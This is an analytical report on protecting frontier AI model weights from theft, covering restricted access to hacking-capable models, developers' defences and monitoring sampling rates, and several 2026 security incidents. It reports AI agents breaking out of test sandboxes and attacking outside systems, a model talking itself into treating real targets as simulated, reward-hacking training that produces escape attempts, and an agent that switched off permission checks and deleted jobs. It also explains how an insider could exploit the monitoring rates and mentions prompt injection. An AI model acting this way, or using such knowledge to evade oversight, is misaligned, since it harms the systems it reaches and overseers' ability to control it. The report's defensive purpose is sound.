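| 95% | 67% |

A stolen model that gives a thief only moderate help in stealing the next one makes little difference overall. If it raised his chance of success from 10 to 40 per cent, to take invented figures, he would still usually fail, and his chance would then fall back to 10 per cent. The danger comes when one theft makes the next almost certain, because the thief may then keep up with the developer for years.

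A developer whose model has been stolen still has the same model as the thief, and it knows its own systems better. If it repairs every flaw the model can find before the next model's weights exist, the stolen copy will be much less useful for stealing them. Limits on outgoing data also slow a thief, whether or not he has a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities. The most dangerous period is the first few months after training, when engineers have yet to repair most of the flaws the model has found.

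An undetected theft is particularly damaging. When Z.ai releases an open-weight model, every developer knows it has lost its head start over that model's users and can patch faster or take systems offline. A state that steals a model has a strong reason to hide the theft, so the victim may keep fixing flaws slowly, thinking it still has months.

### Discoveries that only developers know about

A developer can also have a head start in knowledge. The weaknesses in encryption that AI companies privately disclosed to the US government in 2026 are the clearest example so far. US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computers, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It told operators of military and intelligence networks to immediately speed up their move to stronger encryption, according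 to Hindustan Times.

The two statements are compatible, because an organisation that needs years to replace its encryption has to begin long before anyone can break it. The British and American authorities had been aiming for the start of 2031. WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that Cloudflare's chief executive moved the company's own deadline from 2029 to 2027 "based on new information". Britain is further along than these dates suggest, since about 70 per cent of its internet traffic already has the newer protection.

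A head start of a few months is therefore much too short here, though it might be enough to repair most of a developer's own programs. New encryption also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied, and the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* also raises the risk that a thief could steal the discoveries from a developer. The thief might then learn how to read data he had collected years before.

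### The dispute over restricted access

Restrictions on dangerous models keep them from attackers, but also from most defenders, who are not among the organisations that developers choose. This is a drawback of keeping the restrictions for as long as possible, even if a head start is valuable.

The clearest benefit of the restrictions is that Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable open-weight model, and could start to repair them. AISI adds that releasing open weights is irreversible, and GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak in any case. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past them 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Ament and colleagues met no refusals when they described their attacks on Firefox as a security exercise.

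CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in a July 2026 open letter not to prohibit open-weight models. The companies accepted that the risks were "real and distinct" but argued that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, had such a need that month, when commercial models refused to help it investigate a break-in.

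Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models, and Anthropic sells a closed model. All three companies named above were among Glasswing's first partners, so they were asking for wider access than they themselves needed. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the letter's claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, and wrote that the opposite seemed "at least as likely".

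Restrictions also cause problems for defenders who have access. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI has tried to widen access without dropping its checks. Thousands of professionals take part in Daybreak, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. But a hospital with one overworked administrator may never apply, and would need help installing patches even if it did.

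Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, went further than the letter. In early autumn he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been out for more than a month with little public evidence that much had changed. PHP2Shell and the other flaws followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expects an expensive and turbulent period in which companies have to change how they work with software.

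His evidence is better suited to ordinary crime than to the theft of model weights. The public would have noticed within a month if thousands of criminals had used GLM-5.3 to shut down hospitals, but perhaps nobody would know if one state had used it to get into an AI developer's network. An April release would also have deprived defenders of the months in which Glasswing's partners were finding flaws and attackers had nothing as good. But those partners had repaired only a small share of the flaws by the time GLM-5.3 arrived, so the head start helped defenders less than one would expect from the number of findings.

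The programming blog jyn.dev predicted that Glasswing and Daybreak would run out of time once cheap open models could hack. According to the blog, the remaining hard part is installing the patches. If that is right, wider access would help mostly where people can act on what a model finds, and maintainers of widely used software have the strongest claim to early access.

The leading AI developers always have unrestricted access to their own newest models. They benefit when thieves have to wait for similar access, but it hurts them if their suppliers also have to wait. A cloud provider may well be among the partners chosen for early access, but the small company that maintains a data centre's door locks probably isn't, and an intruder can start with either. Smaller AI developers have the hardest time, because their weights may be worth stealing but they have to ask a competitor for the best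 tool to protect them.

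## How exposed are AI developers' own systems, and what has AI changed there?

The leading AI developers can use the newest vulnerability-finding models before anyone else, but this has not yet made them safe from foreign intelligence agencies. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the level RAND designed to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders. Anthropic had admitted in August that it could not reliably stop a capable state. The companies have published much less about how much AI has improved their defences.

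### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The newspaper took its rating from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has examined how well the two companies protect themselves, told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. She thinks that to stop a country like China, they would have to cut some systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* also reports her warning that this would slow model improvements, at a real economic cost.

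Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the newspaper that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A legal requirement would ease the competitive problem Jeffrey described, because it would slow every company it covered, but it would not slow developers in other countries.

Neither company disputes the rating in the replies reported in the press. Anthropic said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that companies and governments had to work on the problem together. OpenAI called protecting its models a core priority and said it had several layers of defence and used AI in them, according to Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic*.

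Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is better evidence than the newspaper's account, because a company has little reason to make its own defences sound weak. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document, Anthropic built its defences to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several new zero-days. Anthropic believes that no other frontier developer can stop such attackers either, though it presumably knows less about its competitors' defences than about its own.

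Anthropic's standard excludes sophisticated insiders, which may help to explain Rosen's judgement. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so a company could fully meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of SL3. The size of the gap depends on who counts as sophisticated. If the term includes every engineer at a cloud provider who could access the machines, the standard may exclude hundreds of people who do not work for Anthropic.

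The risk report lists ten controls that protect the weights. Two, a limit on how fast data can leave and a rule that two people must approve access, resemble measures that RAND recommends. Others allow only approved programs to run, or make people with powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour. None of the ten is a search for software flaws, by AI or by people. Most would hinder a thief who had already found a flaw, so in practice Anthropic acts as if a developer can't count on fixing every flaw. Anthropic added caveats to six of the controls but redacted the caveats and did not say which six, so an outsider can't tell whether the data limit, for example, covers every copy of the weights.

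Anthropic expects its model weights to become harder to protect, because it keeps adding computers at providers whose security varies and because AI is improving faster than defences are. The company also says that as it checks customers more closely and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. A rival who can no longer copy Claude's abilities cheaply through false accounts may decide that a break-in is worth the expense.

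Thieves could also target models that developers have not released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an exploratory model, called Model 2, that it does not intend to release. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, relays that when Model 2 was given problems Anthropic's researchers had already solved, it found the cause of 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5. Such a model gives its developer a better tool for its own defence than anyone outside has, but a thief who took it would also get help with AI research that is not for sale. thezvi thinks its theft would be extremely bad, and criticises Anthropic for protecting it with defences that are not designed to stop states.

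### What developers have published about using AI on themselves

Google has shown that its AI systems Big Sleep, which looks for vulnerabilities, and CodeMender, which repairs them, work on open-source software. This helps every developer that runs the same software, but it is only indirect evidence about Google's private systems. OpenAI replied to the Financial Times with a statement that contained no figures.

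Anthropic has given the most detail, mainly in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published after its models broke into outside computers during tests. Since developing Mythos Preview, the company has had its models look for weaknesses in the sandboxes that separate training and testing from its other systems. It also has unreleased models try to break out of the software that keeps virtual computers apart, so that engineers can patch whatever they find. An AI reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. The company does not say how many flaws the AI found through any of these measures, how serious they were or how long they took to fix.

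In November, EconoTimes reported a larger number, Anthropic's claim to have fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. A count of fixes doesn't measure how exposed a company still is, because that depends on how many issues remain and how serious they are. An "issue" can be anything from a flaw that gives access to the model weights to an out-of-date program on a test machine.

In one check after the summer's incidents, Anthropic had AI monitors read the transcripts of recent internal tests to see whether any model had escaped its sandbox. In tests that used the company's own sandbox software, the monitors found no model that had broken through to outside systems. They did find that models had exploited various wrong settings, none of which led to harm outside the sandbox. This suggests that careless settings were a more common weakness there than software flaws. But the models were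 trying to complete tests, and a spy trying to steal the weights would have tried other things.

The closest thing to a measured result concerns distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs. Claude models write short notes between actions during long tasks, and a rival can train on these notes. Anthropic therefore has a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, shorten and paraphrase them before the customer sees them. To test its defences against distillation, Anthropic trained other models on transcripts from ordinary use. According to ai.rud.is, these models gained clearly less ability in coding and hacking when the defences were on, but the results for biology were mixed. At the time of its risk report, Anthropic used these defences only on Claude Fable 5 and called them "not yet highly robust" against people who deliberately try to get round them. AI can therefore make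 a model harder to copy through its answers, but this doesn't protect the weights.

### How closely AI watches activity inside Anthropic

Anthropic's main monitoring system is more modest than the AI review of every command that Shlegeris proposed. It reads the records afterwards, it watches employees' AI agents rather than the employees themselves, and it reads only a sample of much of what they do. In mid-July 2026 it covered most employees' use of AI at these rates:

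| Internal AI activity | Share that a monitor reads |
|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning, from the most common agent programs | All |
| Other answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Requests and answers where common coding agents might do something consequential | 25% |
| Other activity with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently |

The first two rows describe a monitor that receives only the model's answers. The other three describe a second monitor, which also receives the requests.

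Suppose an employee uses an agent to look for a way to reach the model weights, and the system samples each step independently. At these rates, if the agent takes ten consequential steps in a common coding program, the second monitor has a 94 per cent chance of reading at least one of them. If the agent takes 100 steps in a less common program where only the 0.2 per cent rate applies, the chance is 18 per cent, so an insider who knows the rates will choose the less common program.

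A monitor that reads a suspicious step may still fail to flag it. The first stage produces so many false alarms that a second stage has to filter them, which cuts their number by a factor of about 185. According to thezvi, the second stage also threw out most of the real problems in two of Anthropic's tests. People then review about 50 of the remaining cases a week. According to the risk report, the monitoring can be switched off in simple ways, which are described only in the unredacted version. A staff member of METR, which tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system early in 2026 and found several more weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

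Anthropic has since extended the system. By the end of August, the monitors covered most other ways employees use agents based on its frontier models. For tests, the company built a separate real-time classifier. When a model tries to get out of its environment, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company later added a similar classifier to its higher-risk training environments. These classifiers are much closer to what Shlegeris proposed, but they cover models in tests and training, and an intruder with a stolen account would be working elsewhere.

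### The people who have to act on the findings

Project Glasswing showed that volunteers can't keep up with the flaws an AI finds. AI developers have far more money and their own engineers, but Anthropic had much the same problem in a different part of its work.

Anthropic's models learn by practising in many training environments, which each set a task and reward success. Some environments are defective because the task is impossible or a model can get the reward by cheating. Automated tools flagged possible defects, and a person then judged each flagged environment. By spring 2026, the company was creating environments faster than it could check them, and new defects were appearing faster than people could remove them. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed real defects as false alarms.

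In April Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the whole system. Over 10 per cent of the environments in use had problems, and Anthropic put them back only after repairing them. These were mostly faults in training rather than security weaknesses. But when an AI searches for vulnerabilities, the steps are the same. The AI flags something, a person judges it and somebody makes the repair. Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer's own staff can become the bottleneck too. It also shows an advantage companies have over volunteer projects, because managers can order everyone to stop adding new things until the repairs are done.

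The security team began a separate effort in the same month. According to Anthropic, it had decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were using so many autonomous agents that the old ways of controlling access were no longer suitable. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from model training to security and safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

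The results were mostly well-known security measures. Fewer people and programs now have permanent access to systems that contain weights. The computing clusters block outgoing connections unless someone has allowed them, and internal programs have to prove their identity to each other. Anthropic also retired old shared services. These changes probably did more to protect the weights than any AI scan it has described, since they limit what a thief can do with a flaw that nobody has found. AI may have done part of the work, but the company doesn't say so and instead reported how many people it had moved.

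In February, Karnofsky judged that stopping state-backed theft in time would take something close to a pause in development. Two months later the company interrupted much of its product work for security, but in August its standard still did not cover theft by capable states. A few months of concentrated effort can evidently remove many weaknesses without bringing a company up to SL4.

### Which failures a scan could have caught

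In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found the most serious known flaw in an AI developer's own systems while taking a cybersecurity test in a supposedly sealed environment. They used the previously unknown flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had first asked those models to search the environment under close supervision, they might well have found the flaw in time for engineers to fix it.

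Before outside testers test a model with reduced safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to have the model look for a way out of its sandbox, first by reading the sandbox's settings and then by trying to escape. Testers run this check without an internet connection and preferably inside a second sandbox. If the model gets out of the first sandbox, it should stop and report how it did so.

Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's investigators, who then used an open-weight model. An AI developer responding to a break-in can remove the refusals from its own model, but its suppliers can't unless the developer has already arranged access for them.

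The table below sorts this case and some other known failures by whether a scan could have caught them. The answers in the last column are rough judgements.

| Failure | Cause | Could a scan have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents get out of a test environment, July 2026 | Unknown software flaw | Yes, since the agents found it |
| Contractors obtain a key to Anthropic's models, spring 2026 | Flaw in a data-collection platform | Probably, if somebody had scanned that platform |
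| Claude models reach the internet during outside tests, from April 2026 | Wrong setting in an outside test environment | Yes, by testing the connection, but not by reading Anthropic's code |
| Anthropic runs contractors' traffic without a biological filter, May 2025 to April 2026 | A setting that switched off the filter | Only if the scanner knew which traffic needed the filter |
| Anthropic accidentally exposes some of its source code, spring 2026 | Files made public by mistake | Not by looking for bugs, but perhaps by checking files before release |
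| Intruders tamper with the open-source tool LiteLLM, 2026 | Malicious change to outside software | Perhaps, by examining the update before installing it |

Only the first two began with an ordinary software flaw. The contractors worked for companies that label data for Anthropic, and the key let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They did not get any weights, but they breached the restrictions meant to give defenders a head start, and they did not need to break into Anthropic's core network to do it.

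The missing biological filter shows why a scanner has to be given the rules a system should follow. About 50,000 contractors had roughly 133 million exchanges with models while the filter was off. No program had crashed and no intruder had got in, so a search for bugs would have found nothing unusual. The setting also stopped the system from recording what the filter would have flagged, and those records might have alerted somebody. A scanner could have caught the problem if an engineer had written down that all traffic from contractors must pass through the filter. With that rule, a person could also have checked for this, but a person is unlikely to do so every day for eleven months.

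Preventing an accidental release of source code requires a different kind of check, because code with no flaws can still be published by mistake. A developer could have an AI review every package before publication for anything that should stay private. This is a fairly easy task for a language model, and much cheaper than searching the same code for vulnerabilities.

Developers also noticed several of these failures late or learned of them from others. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned about the contractors' key from an outside tip after the route had been open for several weeks, then cut off their access within 90 minutes. The first of the incidents in outside tests happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began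 to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own case. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face on 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in by then.

These delays matter more for weight theft than the flaws do. A thief may need only hours to copy the weights, so if a developer takes a week to discover an intrusion, only limits on outgoing data can stop the thief from getting everything. Anthropic has since said it has added more thorough monitoring, but only another incident or a realistic exercise would show how much sooner it would now notice an intrusion.

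The list of failures is also a poor sample. Most of the entries come from Anthropic, largely because it publishes more about its mistakes, so they don't show that it is the least secure developer. The table would omit any theft of model weights that a state had carried out undetected.

### A security AI as a target and a source of harm

An AI that looks for security weaknesses throughout a company needs to read a lot of internal information, which may include all the source code, network diagrams, account lists and activity logs. If it also fixes the weaknesses it finds, it must be able to change programs and settings. An attacker who takes control of it gets a map of the network and a list of unfixed flaws, and perhaps a way to add new ones.

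An attacker might gain control of a developer's AI agent by stealing an account that can give it instructions, or by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text it will read, such as a code comment or an error report. The risk report argues that prompt injection is harder than it sounds. Anyone who could reliably take over other people's AI agents could use them for free computing, so criminals have a strong financial reason to do it on a large scale, yet as far as Anthropic knows, nobody has succeeded. This is some reassurance about criminals, who need a method that works repeatedly, but less about spies, who may need it to work only once, against one company, and can spend a year on it.

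The AI can also do damage without an attacker. The risk report describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Nobody was logging this employee's use of AI. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete its own jobs and deleted the others by mistake, but can't be sure without records. It says new controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks, but its monitoring did not yet cover every employee or everything that happens on such clusters.

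An agent doing security work may be more dangerous than that one, because it has to be good at breaking into systems and willing to do it. Developers remove some of a model's safeguards for this work, since otherwise it would refuse. In July 2026 AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, without their usual safeguards and with access to the internet. In ten of the runs a model acted against real targets outside the exercise, according to ai.rud.is, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. That 8 per cent rate can't be applied to a developer's own network, which is a different setting, though a security AI there would work under some of the same conditions.

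Anthropic's preliminary explanation is that its models recklessly pursued a narrow goal and explained away signs that they were dealing with the real world. In one of the earlier incidents, Mythos 5 correctly worked out that its next step would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself that they were simulated. An AI searching a company's systems for flaws could likewise mistake a live server for a test copy.

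Training can make this worse. As an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack the company's internal systems to get a better score. The company's public models did not go nearly as far in the same simulations. So the security of a developer's network seems to depend a good deal on how carefully it trains its models, including the quality of its training environments. Until April, Anthropic had been producing these environments faster than it could check them.

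Whether a security AI is worth the risk depends on how much it prevents and how much it adds. Suppose a developer has a 20 per cent chance each year of losing its weights through a software flaw, and an AI with wide access reduces this to 10 per cent. Suppose also that the AI brings a separate 3 per cent chance of a loss, because somebody takes it over or it does something harmful itself. If the two dangers are independent, the total is

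1 − (0.90 × 0.97) = 12.7 per cent

The developer is much better off than before, and would still be better off unless the added risk rose above about 11 per cent. But an AI with less access might do as well. If it could only read code and settings, it might reduce the original risk to 12 per cent instead of 10 and add only half a per cent of its own, for a total of 12.4 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that a developer doesn't have to give the most access to the AI that is best at finding bugs.

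A developer can divide the work between two AIs. One reads the code and reports flaws but can't change anything or connect to the internet. The other writes patches on a separate copy of the program, and an engineer decides whether to install them. Neither can load the weights, and a different model reads the records of what both have done. This slows repairs, because each one again has to wait for a person. A developer may accept the delay for the programs that handle weights and let the AI make repairs alone on less important machines. The developer then has to make sure that an intruder can't get from those machines to the weights.
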